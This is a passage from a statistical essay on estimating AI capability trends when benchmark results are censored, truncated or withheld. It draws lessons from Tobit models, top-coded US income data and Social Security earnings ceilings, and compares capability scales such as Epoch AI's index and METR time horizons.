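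The same rule applies to any result that narrows the value to a range. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models that learn to predict measurements in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*. They treat a measurement rounded to 1.2 as the interval from 1.15 to 1.25, and a laboratory result given as a bound as every value beyond that bound. The model is scored on the total probability it assigns to the possible values. About a third of the labels in their data on drugs and heart safety are bounds. According to the paper, the usual practice is to discard such labels or replace each with a single number, which are the two shortcuts that flattened the line above.

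Yan and colleagues also state that, for the rule to be valid, every value compatible with a report must have been equally likely to produce that report. A fixed cut-off meets this condition, because scores of 2.1 and 4 would both be reported as "above 2". A developer who chooses the bound after seeing the score may violate it. If a company describes a score of 95.3% as "above 95%" but would describe 99% as "above 98%", then "above 95%" means something closer to "between 95% and 98%". Tobit would still treat 99% as possible and tend to overestimate the model's performance.

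A truncated sample needs its own likelihood because it contains only exact scores and no censored cases. Each factor is the height of the bell curve at the observed score divided by the probability that a model from that date would appear in the record. For example, a model scores 1.5 in year 4, when the true average is 4. The curve's height at 1.5 is 0.018, and only 2.3% of that year's models score low enough to appear. Dividing the height by that probability gives about 0.77. The score is therefore ordinary among those that could appear, although it would be very surprising among all of that year's scores.

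The truncated likelihood also recovers the true slope in a large sample if its assumptions hold, but much less precisely than Tobit. With 20 models a year in the example, the large-sample formulas give the slope a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.07 if every score is public, 0.11 for Tobit and 0.27 for the truncated version. A truncated sample would need nearly six times as many models to match Tobit's precision. Knowing that a hidden result exists, and when it dates from, therefore makes the slope estimate much more precise even if the score is never published.

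*Heteroscedastic Censored and Truncated Regression with crch*, by Messner, Mayr and Zeileis, describes software for the statistics language R that fits both censored and truncated models. The analyst still has to specify whether the sample is censored or truncated.

### Simulations of growth under a limit

Psychologists have studied ceilings in tests that people take repeatedly. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a review by Uttl that found ceilings in at least half of the tasks that test memory for word pairs. Repeated testing makes the problem worse because people improve and more of them reach the top mark. The same problem occurs when successive AI models are tested on the same benchmark.

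Wang and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 200 people taking a test on five occasions. The average true score rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5. They then capped scores at 15, 14 or 13. With the cap at 13, the share of people at the cap rose from under 1% on the first occasion to 43% on the last.

| Ceiling | At the ceiling on the last occasion | Estimated gain, ordinary model | Estimated gain, Tobit | Correct choice of a straight line over a curve, ordinary model |
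|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | | 95.4% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | 5.00 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | 5.00 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | 5.00 | 0% |

With the lowest ceiling, a standard statistical test rejected the true straight line in favour of a curve in all 500 simulations (last column). Scores seemed to level off although the underlying growth was steady. An analyst who fitted a curve to saturated AI benchmark scores could therefore find a slowdown that came entirely from the benchmark's ceiling.

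Tobit was more accurate, with little loss of precision. Across simulations, its estimates of the gain had a standard deviation of 0.16 under the lowest ceiling, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary model with no ceiling. Deleting everyone who reached the ceiling still gave biased results, as did treating the ceiling scores as missing and filling them in with a standard method that assumes data are missing at random.

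The researchers also compared the methods on real memory tests in which 608 adults tried four times to recall the same list of 12 words. On the fourth attempt, 44% of the youngest group recalled every word, compared with 16% of the oldest. The ordinary model estimated that the youngest group had improved least, by 3.57 words, compared with 3.81 for the oldest. Tobit reversed the order, estimating 4.30 for the youngest and 3.96 for the oldest. The true figures are unknown, so this does not prove Tobit right, but it shows that a ceiling can reverse a comparison between groups. The same could happen when comparing two AI developers if one reaches the ceiling more often.

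However, a Tobit estimate can differ from an ordinary model's for reasons other than the ceiling. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of mood ratings after class were at the top of a seven-point scale. The estimated effect of mood before class rose from 0.28 in an ordinary model to 0.63 in a Tobit model. Some of the increase may come from how the models handled repeated ratings by the same child. The ordinary model was multilevel, so it allowed for differences between children, whereas the Tobit model adjusted only its margins of error.

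The simulations of Wang and colleagues also suited Tobit, since the data had normal errors and the researchers gave the model the correct ceiling. Bandreddi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. In each of 1,000 rounds, they simulated 1,000 people measured at five times, with measurements below a lower limit recorded as zero. Time was the only explanatory variable.

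A hurdle model uses one equation for whether a result crosses the limit and another for its size. Tobit is the special case in which the same line determines both. Comparing the two models therefore checks whether one line fits both parts of Amemiya's likelihood.

| How the data arose | True effect of time | Tobit | Hurdle model | Ordinary model, visible values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line and a fixed limit, as Tobit assumes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
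| Visible values grow, but the chance of crossing the limit stays constant | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | |
| More zeros than one line can explain | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.01 | |

When its assumptions held, Tobit was accurate, while dropping the zeros reduced the estimated effect by about a fifth. In the two cases where the assumptions failed, Tobit was wrong by 28% and 35%, in opposite directions. Its estimate therefore cannot serve as a safe minimum or maximum for the rate of progress unless the analyst knows how the assumptions fail.

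Both failures could occur with AI results. If developers raised their publishing threshold as models improved, the share of hidden results could stay constant while the published scores rose. An analyst who assumed a fixed threshold would then underestimate progress, as in the second row. If developers also hid many results for reasons unrelated to the threshold, Tobit would still treat every hidden result as a high score and might exaggerate progress, as in the third row.

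Bandreddi and colleagues advise fitting a hurdle model as a check whenever Tobit is used. This is sensible for a medical study with thousands of measurements but harder with AI results, because a hurdle model has more quantities to estimate and can become unstable when data are sparse. It also makes no assumption about values beyond the limit, which in a frontier trend are the scores of the strongest AI models. A hurdle model can therefore give reason to doubt a Tobit estimate, but it can't estimate the missing scores.

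### The premises behind a Tobit trend

No statistical check can establish that the Tobit model is right. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Tobit Models* (Acerenza, Bartalotti and Veneri, 2022) develops a test that looks for every visible sign that the model is wrong, but also proves that a process violating the model's assumptions can always produce the same visible data. In the running example, the record shows that 84% of the scores in year 3 are above 2, but not whether they cluster at 2.5 or spread out to 6. The model fills that gap by assuming a normal curve, and an analyst needs outside reasons to believe that assumption.

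For a Tobit estimate to recover the rate of AI progress, six things must be true:

1. Capability rises in a straight line on the scale the analyst uses. If it doesn't, there is no single rate b to recover, and early exact scores are a poor guide to later hidden ones.
2. The analyst knows the cut-off for each censored result. A bound such as "above 65%" supplies a number, but that number has to be the real limit.
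3. Withholding depends only on whether a score crosses the cut-off. Among the scores beyond it, a narrow pass and a spectacular one must be equally likely to go unpublished.
4. The analyst knows how many results are hidden and the date of each. Without this information only the truncated likelihood is available, with its much larger margin of error.
5. The errors are normal and have the same standard deviation at every date. Amemiya shows that Tobit generally loses its consistency if either condition fails, whereas least squares on complete data does not.
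6. Enough exact scores remain in the period of interest. In year 4 of the example only about one score in 44 is exact, so the data could hardly show whether progress had sped up since year 3.

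## What top-coded income data taught about the method

The US Census Bureau asks tens of thousands of households about their incomes every year and hides the highest answers from the public. Economists have tried to correct for the missing amounts since at least the 1980s. A few of them later gained access to most of the hidden answers, so their work shows how well such corrections perform on real data.

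### Why the survey hides high incomes

The Census Bureau interviews about 57,000 households a month for the Current Population Survey. Each March it also asks how much income each household member received in the previous year from each source, such as wages, interest or a pension. To protect respondents' confidentiality, the Bureau top-codes the public file, replacing any amount above a set cut-off. Until 1995 the replacement was the cut-off itself, so a person who reported wages of a million dollars in 1990 appears in the file with $99,999.

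Bureau staff use an internal file with higher limits. Computers in the 1970s stored only five digits per amount, so the file could not hold amounts above $99,999. The Bureau has kept internal limits since then, partly to guard against typing errors and partly to stop a few very large incomes from distorting the annual statistics. *Using the P90/P10 Index to Measure US Inequality Trends* (Burkhauser, Feng and Jenkins, 2007) lists both sets of limits. The table gives these limits for wages and salaries up to 1986 and for a person's main earnings after that.

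| Income year | Public cut-off | Internal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | $50,000 | $99,999 |
| 1981–1983 | $75,000 | $99,999 |
| 1984 | $99,999 | $99,999 |
| 1985–1986 | $99,999 | $250,000 |
| 1987–1992 | $99,999 | $299,999 |
| 1993 | $99,999 | $999,999 |
| 1994 | $99,999 | $1,099,999 |
| 1995–2001 | $150,000 | $1,099,999 |
| 2002–2004 | $200,000 | $1,099,999 |

The public cut-off stayed at $99,999 for eleven years while incomes rose, so it hid the exact incomes of more and more people. *Estimating Trends in US Income Inequality Using the Current Population Survey* (Burkhauser, Feng and colleagues, 2008) reports that the share of people with some top-coded income in their household grew from just under 1% in 1975 to nearly 6% in 2006. Measured inequality grows too slowly while the cut-off is fixed, then jumps when the cut-off is raised.

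Two such jumps appear in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The first is in the public data for 1995, when the Bureau began replacing each top-coded amount with the average of the hidden amounts for similar people. This improvement in the data made recorded inequality rise sharply. The jump disappeared when Burkhauser and colleagues used the internal file to calculate such averages for earlier years.

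The second jump is in the internal data for 1993. That year the Bureau more than tripled the internal limit on main earnings and also redesigned the survey. The Gini coefficient rose by 5.85% in one year, after rising by an average of 0.74% a year since 1975. To separate the two causes, Burkhauser and colleagues applied "consistent censoring". For each source of income, they found the year in which the limit hid the largest share of amounts, then hid the same share in every other year. The jump shrank to 3.24%, which suggests the new limits caused part of it. The comparison is imperfect because hiding the top of the distribution also shrinks any real change there.

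Many researchers tried to avoid the problem by measuring inequality as the ratio of income at the 90th percentile to income at the 10th, reasoning that far fewer than 10% of people had top-coded incomes. But the Bureau top-codes each source of income separately, so a household with a moderate total can still have a top-coded source. In 1998 the Bureau lowered the public cut-off for interest from $99,999 to $35,000 and for dividends from $99,999 to $15,000. In the 2007 paper, Burkhauser and colleagues show that the ratio then fell from 8.23 to 7.98 when they used the cut-offs in place of the hidden amounts, but only from about 8.3 to 8.2 in the internal data.

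Top-coding can also distort comparisons between groups. Earlier studies had found that a college degree raised women's wages by a larger percentage than men's. Hubbard (2011), in *The Phantom Gender Difference in the College Wage Premium*, attributed the difference to top-coding, which affects male graduates most because more of them have very high earnings. Suppose that graduates of both sexes really earn 60% more than non-graduates, and that top-coding lowers the recorded average for male graduates by 10% but doesn't change the other averages. The recorded premium is then 44% for men and 60% for women. If male graduates' wages kept rising past a fixed cut-off, the recorded gap would widen and look like a real trend.

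### Imputing the hidden incomes

Consistent censoring makes the years comparable but gives no information about the incomes it leaves out. Burkhauser and colleagues therefore also imputed the hidden amounts, filling them in with values drawn from a fitted curve. *Measuring Inequality Using Censored Data* (Jenkins, Burkhauser and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure in five steps.

1. Fit a curve to the household incomes of one year by maximum likelihood, handling exact and censored incomes as the Tobit model does.
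2. For each censored income, draw a random value from the part of the curve above the limit.
3. Calculate the Gini coefficient from the exact and the imputed incomes together.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 100 times.
5. Average the 100 results. The margin of error combines ordinary sampling error with the variation between the 100 data sets.

The curve is a Generalized Beta distribution of the second kind (GB2), whose height at income y is

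f(y) = a y^(ap−1) / (b^(ap) B(p, q) [1 + (y/b)^a]^(p+q)).

Here b sets the scale, while a, p and q set the shape. B(p, q) is a constant that makes the total area under the curve 1. At very high incomes, the share of people above y falls in proportion to y^(−aq), so the curve allows for far more extreme values than a normal distribution. The researchers fitted it only to the richest 70% of people so that low incomes would not distort the fit at the top.

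For the second step, let F(y) be the share of the fitted distribution below y, t the limit, and u a random number between 0 and 1. The imputed income is

ŷ = F^(−1)(F(t) + u[1 − F(t)]).

If 97% of the distribution lies below the limit and u is 0.5, the formula gives the income at the 98.5th percentile, halfway through the hidden 3%.

Random draws preserve the differences among the rich, which a single average would erase. The Bureau's averages in the public data made the margins of error too small. Jenkins and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient for 2004 differed significantly from those for five earlier years when they used these averages, but only from the one for 1995 when they used imputed internal data.

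Unlike a Tobit trend, the procedure fits a separate curve to each year, so the researchers didn't have to assume that inequality changes in a straight line. They could do this because each year's sample is huge. The 2004 sample covered 207,925 people in 75,660 households. They also treated the fitted values of a, b, p and q as the true values, which matters little with so many people. With only the 13 models behind Epoch AI's recent frontier trend, uncertainty about the curve would be much too large to ignore.

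An older and simpler method assumes that incomes above the limit t follow a Pareto distribution, so the share of those incomes that exceed y is (t/y)^α. A single number, α, describes the whole upper tail, and the average income above the limit is αt/(α − 1). If α is 3, that average is 1.5 times the limit. Some labour economists multiply every top-coded wage by 1.5, which implies the same average. But the result is sensitive to α, and the average rises to twice the limit if α is 2 and three times the limit if α is 1.5.

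Jenkins and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Fichtenbaum and Shahidi that applied the Pareto method to the survey for 1967 to 1984 and raised the estimated Gini coefficients by 0.9% to 7.3%. They object that the method gave every top-coded income in a year the same value and that the Pareto curve may fit the survey poorly. The method also assumes a single limit above which incomes are hidden, but top-coded household incomes are scattered through the distribution. It is still used for earnings, as in *Using the Pareto Distribution to Improve Estimates of Topcoded Earnings* (Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore, 2014).

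### The slowdown after 1993

Burkhauser and colleagues compared several ways of handling the hidden incomes. The table shows the average yearly change in the Gini coefficient under each.

| Data and correction | 1975–1992 | 1992–1993 | 1993–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, uncorrected | 0.74% | 5.85% | 0.14% |
| Public, consistent censoring | 0.75% | 1.93% | 0.23% |
| Internal, consistent censoring | 0.74% | 3.24% | 0.21% |
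| Public, imputed | 0.82% | 2.34% | 0.30% |
| Internal, imputed | 0.77% | 6.63% | 0.20% |

In all five series, the growth of inequality slowed by between about two thirds and four fifths after 1993. The finding does not depend on the GB2 curve, since the two series with consistent censoring don't use it. The published version of the study (Burkhauser, Feng and colleagues, 2011) kept the conclusion that the rise "slowed markedly after 1993".

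For 1993 itself, imputation gave a rise of 6.63% with the internal data but only 2.34% with the public data. The public cut-off for main earnings was $99,999 in both years, so the public file presumably missed much of the change in how the survey recorded very high earnings. An imputed value reflects only what the visible incomes imply about the hidden ones. A Tobit estimate of AI capability would likewise miss the size of a sudden jump among models whose scores are all hidden.

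The conclusion also depends on the measure of inequality. For an index that gives more weight to low incomes, the tests showed no significant slowdown in any series. The choice of correction matters most for half the squared coefficient of variation, an index that gives most weight to top incomes and so depends most on the hidden ones. Between 1992 and 1993, this index rose by 147% in the imputed internal data, 11% in the imputed public data and 4% in the public data with consistent censoring.

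### Checks against internal data and tax records

To test the method directly, the researchers imputed incomes from the public data alone and compared the results with those from the internal data. The two sets of Gini coefficients were nearly identical before 1993. From 1993 on they averaged 0.431 and 0.439, although the public file had several times as many censored incomes. The results for 1999 remain unexplained. Imputation from the public data put inequality above that of the neighbouring years, while both series that drew on the internal data put it below.

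This test still leaves out the highest incomes, because about 0.5% of people have censored incomes even in the internal file. The GB2 curve fits the visible internal incomes almost perfectly, but Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the imputed values because they had no access to the true ones.

As a partial check, Burkhauser and colleagues compared their estimates with those of Piketty and Saez, who used US tax data to measure the share of income going to the richest groups.

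| Group | Survey with imputation, 1975 to 2004 | Tax records, 1975 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 95th to 99th percentile | 10.5% to 12.5% | 13% to 15.1% |
| Richest 1% | 5.4% to 9.8% | 8.0% to 16.1% |

For the group just below the top 1%, the survey and the tax records show almost the same increase. The levels differ partly because only the survey counts government benefits as income. For the richest 1%, the tax records show a rise of 8.1 percentage points, nearly twice the survey's 4.4.

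Neither figure is reliable. A third of the survey's increase occurred in 1993, mostly because of the redesign. About half of the increase in the tax data occurred between 1986 and 1988, when a tax reform gave the very rich a reason to report business income as wages. Without those years, the increases would be closer, at about 2.9 and 4 points. Burkhauser and colleagues concluded that any large rise in inequality after 1993 must have been confined to the richest 1%, and that neither source could show how much that group had gained.

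This is the least encouraging result in the income research for estimating AI trends. The corrections passed their tests for the poorest 99% of people, where most incomes were visible anyway. A frontier trend concerns only the best models, which are much more comparable to the richest 1%.

### Tobit and a moving tax ceiling

Economists have also applied Tobit and related methods directly to trends in earnings. One group of studies examined whether the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned job discrimination, raised the earnings of Black men relative to white men. Chay (1997), in *An Empirical Analysis of Black Economic Progress Over Time*, linked men's survey answers to Social Security records of their earnings from 1957 to 1975. The records show earnings only up to the maximum subject to Social Security tax.

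The real value of that ceiling changed considerably during the period, and so did the extent of censoring, as Chay and Honoré (1998) point out in *Estimation of Semiparametric Censored Regression Models*. A ceiling that hides more of white men's earnings than of Black men's makes the racial gap look smaller than it is. When the ceiling moves, the recorded gap can change even if relative pay doesn't.

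Chay estimated the effect of the Act both by maximum likelihood with normal errors, as in Tobit, and by a method that relied on quantiles such as the median and did not require normal errors. Very low earnings were too common for the errors to be normal, yet the two methods gave very similar effects. Chay inferred that the normal model was wrong in the same way every year, so its bias cancelled out when he measured change. The bias did not cancel out when he also used the estimated spread of earnings to identify the effect. Chay and Powell (2001), in *Semiparametric Censored Regression Models*, likewise found that the earnings of Black and white men in the South converged significantly after 1964.

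Tobit failed in another study of capped Social Security earnings. Duleep and Regets (2012), in *The Civil Rights Act and the Earnings of Lower Income Hispanic Men*, compared Tobit estimates of white men's average earnings with averages from uncensored data. The estimates were "substantially off" in years when the ceiling hid the earnings of more than half of white men. Because changes in the ceiling coincided with the Civil Rights Act, the Tobit estimates also exaggerated the improvement after 1964.

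This shows that knowing the cut-off is not enough for an accurate estimate. The Social Security ceiling was public and exact in every year, but once it hid most of the earnings, the estimated average depended heavily on the assumed normal curve, and the error varied with the ceiling. This does not refute Chay, who estimated changes in relative earnings within narrow age groups, not the average for all white men.

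Duleep and Regets avoided the problem by estimating each minority worker's chance of earning more than the 20th percentile of white men's earnings, a threshold well below the ceiling. Among Black men with less than 12 years of schooling, they used their model to attribute increases in that chance of 17.3 percentage points in the South and 8.9 points elsewhere to the period after 1964. The southern result agrees in direction with Chay's. It doesn't measure changes among the best-paid workers, just as a trend among mid-ranking AI models would provide little evidence about the frontier.

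German social insurance records have a similar ceiling, because they show the wages employers report only up to the limit on contributions. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gartner and Rässler that imputed the hidden wages for 1991 to 2001 from lognormal distributions, which assume that the logarithm of the wage follows a normal curve. *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality* (Card, Heining and Kline, 2013) used Tobit for the same purpose. The steps resemble those for the US survey, except that the fitted model can account for characteristics such as age and education, so two workers at the same limit can have different expected wages.

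### The income data and the AI record

When researchers trusted the corrections for top-coded incomes, it was because they could verify the relevant facts about the data. The agencies published the cut-offs and applied them to everyone. Top-coded cases stayed in the files, most amounts were exact, and researchers could check the results against other data. The table compares these conditions with the AI record.

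| Condition | Income data | AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Known cut-off | Published for each source and year | Known for a perfect score or METR's 16-hour limit, but usually not for a decision to withhold |
| Same rule for every case | Yes, within each source and year | True of a test's ceiling, but developers can decide case by case what to publish |
| Known number of hidden cases | Yes, because top-coded people remain in the file | Known for some dropped tests, but not for classified tests or unreleased models |
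| Many exact values | At least 94% of people had no top-coded household income in each year from 1995 to 2004 | 13 models in Epoch AI's frontier trend since September 2024 |
| Independent check | Internal survey data and tax records | Outside tests of public models, but little for models that outsiders cannot use |
| Target of the estimate | Usually the whole population | Only the strongest models |

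## Which capability scale the trend is measured on

An analyst who fits a Tobit trend to AI results must first choose a capability scale. Economists who estimate top-coded incomes can work in dollars, and a dollar is the same unit at $50,000 as at $500,000, but capability has no such unit. The choice of scale matters because Tobit fills in the hidden results by extending a straight line, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

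### One set of scores, three straight lines

Suppose a test consists of one-hour tasks, and the best models of years 0, 1 and 2 score 25%, 50% and 71%. Developers report only that the best models of years 3, 4 and 5 score above 75%.

An analyst could fit a straight line to the percentage scores, to their log-odds, or to the logarithm of the time horizon. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, and on this scale the S-shaped curve σ becomes a straight line. Converting scores to time horizons requires an assumption, which here is that a model runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, and the three exact scores correspond to horizons of half an hour, one hour and two hours.

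| Year | Public record | Line in percentage points | Line in log-odds | Line in log time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 48% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | above 75% | 94% | 87% (5 hours) | 84% (4 hours) |
| 4 | above 75% | 117% | 95% (13 hours) | 92% (8 hours) |
| 5 | above 75% | 140% | 98% (34 hours) | 96% (16 hours) |

All three lines pass within two percentage points of the exact scores and agree with the bounds. The first predicts impossible scores from year 4 on. The other two remain plausible. Their predicted scores for year 5 differ by only two points, but one implies a time horizon twice as long as the other. The horizon grows about 2.6-fold a year on the log-odds line and twofold on the log-horizon line. More results reported only as "above 75%" would not help to choose between them.

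### A scale built from many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues estimate capability from multiple tests. They fit every capability C, difficulty D and slope α in the formula score = σ(α(C − D)) by minimizing the squared error between the predicted scores and the 1,324 actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone do not determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave each predicted score unchanged, as would doubling all of them and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

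On this scale the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method estimates capabilities without using release dates, so it does not force the trend to be straight. The slope changed little when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, with 95% of the resulting estimates between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date mattered more. Adding the few models from before 2023 lowered the slope to 0.42, and a fit with one break gave slopes of 0.35 before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A single straight line therefore describes the trend only roughly, even though the trend looks fairly straight on this scale.

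To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related capability to METR's time horizons. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in log horizon. A gain of 0.55 units in a year corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. A linear trend in C is therefore nearly linear in log time horizon.

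A single number may not measure capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that similar methods often extract a number that mostly reflects model size.

### Clipping the prediction and clipping the score

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

predicted score = clip(α(C − D)),

where clip(x) equals x between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. In cross-validation, which tests a model on scores left out of the fit, this version explained 86.8% of the variation and the S-curve 86.4%. On AIC, a measure of how well a model fits the data it was fitted to, the S-curve came out slightly ahead. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either curve.

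The clipped line resembles a two-limit Tobit model, which has both a floor and a ceiling. The difference is the point at which the error e enters:

clipped line: score = clip(α(C − D)) + e

two-limit Tobit: score = clip(α(C − D) + e)

The first formula limits the prediction and then adds an error, while the second, Tobit, adds the error and then limits the result. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about the typical size in the cross-validation, and the line gives a model 95% before any clipping. Under the first formula, the model's average score is 95%, and 31% of its possible scores exceed 100%. Under Tobit, those scores become exactly 100%, and the average falls to 93%.

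The order of clipping and adding noise matters most for the strongest models. Suppose two candidate values for one model's capability give unclipped predictions of 110% and 130%. If the model scores 97%, the clipped fit has an error of three points for either value, because both predictions are clipped to 100%. Under Tobit, that score is about 100 times more probable with the lower value. If the model scores 100%, the two values fit equally well in the clipped fit, but Tobit mildly favours the higher one, which gives full marks a probability of 99.9% rather than 84%.

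The clipped fit stops a perfect score from pulling the capability estimate down, but it provides no information about how far above the ceiling the model is likely to be, so it does not correct for censoring.

### How far harder tests replace a correction

Combining benchmarks of different difficulty serves much of the same purpose as a censoring correction. A score near the ceiling gives little information about capability, but if the same model scores 40% on a harder test, that score determines the estimate almost entirely, without the analyst having to guess what the easy test missed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" for this reason.

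The claim holds as long as some test in the collection is still hard enough, so someone has to keep adding harder tests. Designers cannot easily build one test that stays useful for long. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measures precisely over a narrow range, and varying their difficulty widely to cover a broad range leaves few questions at each level.

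If a model scored 100% on every test, the method of Ho and colleagues would give a capability estimate that depended on its penalty for extreme values. The S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so without the penalty the estimate would rise without limit. Human testing has the same problem. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, reanalysed answers to a law school admission test on a scale from 0% (no mastery) to 100% (full mastery). A perfect score gave an estimate of 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimation method.

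Faulty questions make the limit harder to see, because they put a test's real ceiling below 100%. Where Epoch AI knows the error rate, it rescales scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors. A raw score of 48% on those tiers becomes 84%, since only 57% was attainable. Epoch AI also adjusts scores so that the score expected from guessing counts as zero.

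Unknown faults are more of a problem. If a test's real ceiling is 95% and nobody has noticed, a score of 94% looks like an ordinary exact result, 2.8 units above the test's difficulty if α = 1. Correcting for the ceiling would raise the score to 98.9%, or 4.5 units above the difficulty. Setting the Tobit cut-off at 100% would be a similar mistake, because the model would then treat a nearly saturated result as an exact measurement.

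The ECI now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, the latest frontier model in the September data, a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the ECI's trend of 14 points a year, the width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress. It is more than twice as wide as the interval for o1, a frontier model from December 2024. The extra width may not come only from a shortage of hard tests, because Epoch AI fixes the scale at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and Fable 5, unlike o1, lies outside the range between them.

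Combining benchmarks also doesn't help when a model has too few public scores. Epoch AI requires at least four, and Claude Mythos Preview has no entry in the September data. If it would have set a record in April 2026, the frontier trend is missing that point and may include later models that were not the best when released.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic built its own version of the index to check whether its progress had sped up with Mythos Preview. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Among the models that had advanced its own frontier, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier ones and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

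Unlike a slope, this ratio does not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the scale. Converting capability units into ECI points multiplies both slopes by the same number, which cancels out. But reading the ratio as acceleration assumes that a unit represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If one unit at the top represented half as much progress as one unit lower down, a measured ratio of 2 would mean no acceleration.

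The ratio also depends on very few models. When the break comes immediately before Mythos Preview, the later slope depends almost entirely on that model's score, which is one of the least certain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for it, and Anthropic describes the supply of hard ones as a bottleneck. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower the score.

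Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by refitting the index as of each earlier release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It concluded that its trajectory had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied considerably with the method.

Simulations by Ho and colleagues give another reason for caution about the lower end of the range. They applied a similar two-line test to artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. When the pace did double, the test usually detected the change within two or three months. However, the simulations kept only scores between about 5% and 95%, which assumes that benchmarks of suitable difficulty exist, and Anthropic lacked such benchmarks for Mythos Preview.

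### Curves that agree until the data run out

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, but the shape of its trend is still uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) refits METR's results with a model that gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. It tests four curves for ability over time: a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four predict held-out results about equally well. The table shows when each curve would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work.

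| Curve for ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

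The intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats the human task times as exact, a limitation acknowledged in the post. A member of METR's team replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. After a refit with METR's older results, the four curves still predicted about equally well, although they all fitted poorly around a visible kink in the older data.

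In censored regression, a lower bound is evidence only against curves that fall below it. METR's bound of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview could weaken the case for a curve that levels off early, but it cannot distinguish a straight line from an accelerating one if both are already above 16 hours. An exact result could distinguish them if it were precise enough.

The individual horizons also depend on modelling choices. METR's March 2026 note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the end of METR's task suite and therefore the most sensitive to these choices. Replacing the S-curve that relates task length to success with other reasonable curves changed the model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The table lists some other changes. Its last column converts each one into months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3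 months, the estimate from the four-curve analysis when ability follows a straight line.

| Treatment of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Difference in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours | |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 1.8 |
| Adjusting for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.8 |
| Using only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3.2 |

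In the second row, better performance oddly lowers the estimate. Opus 4.6 fails a few tasks that should be trivial, and the S-curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% sooner.

Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the horizons of recent models and affect older ones less, so they would lower both the trend's slope and its latest point. METR considers task selection a greater source of uncertainty than any of these choices. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

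### Whether capability has equal units

A trend's slope measures the rate of progress only if one unit represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability meets this condition.

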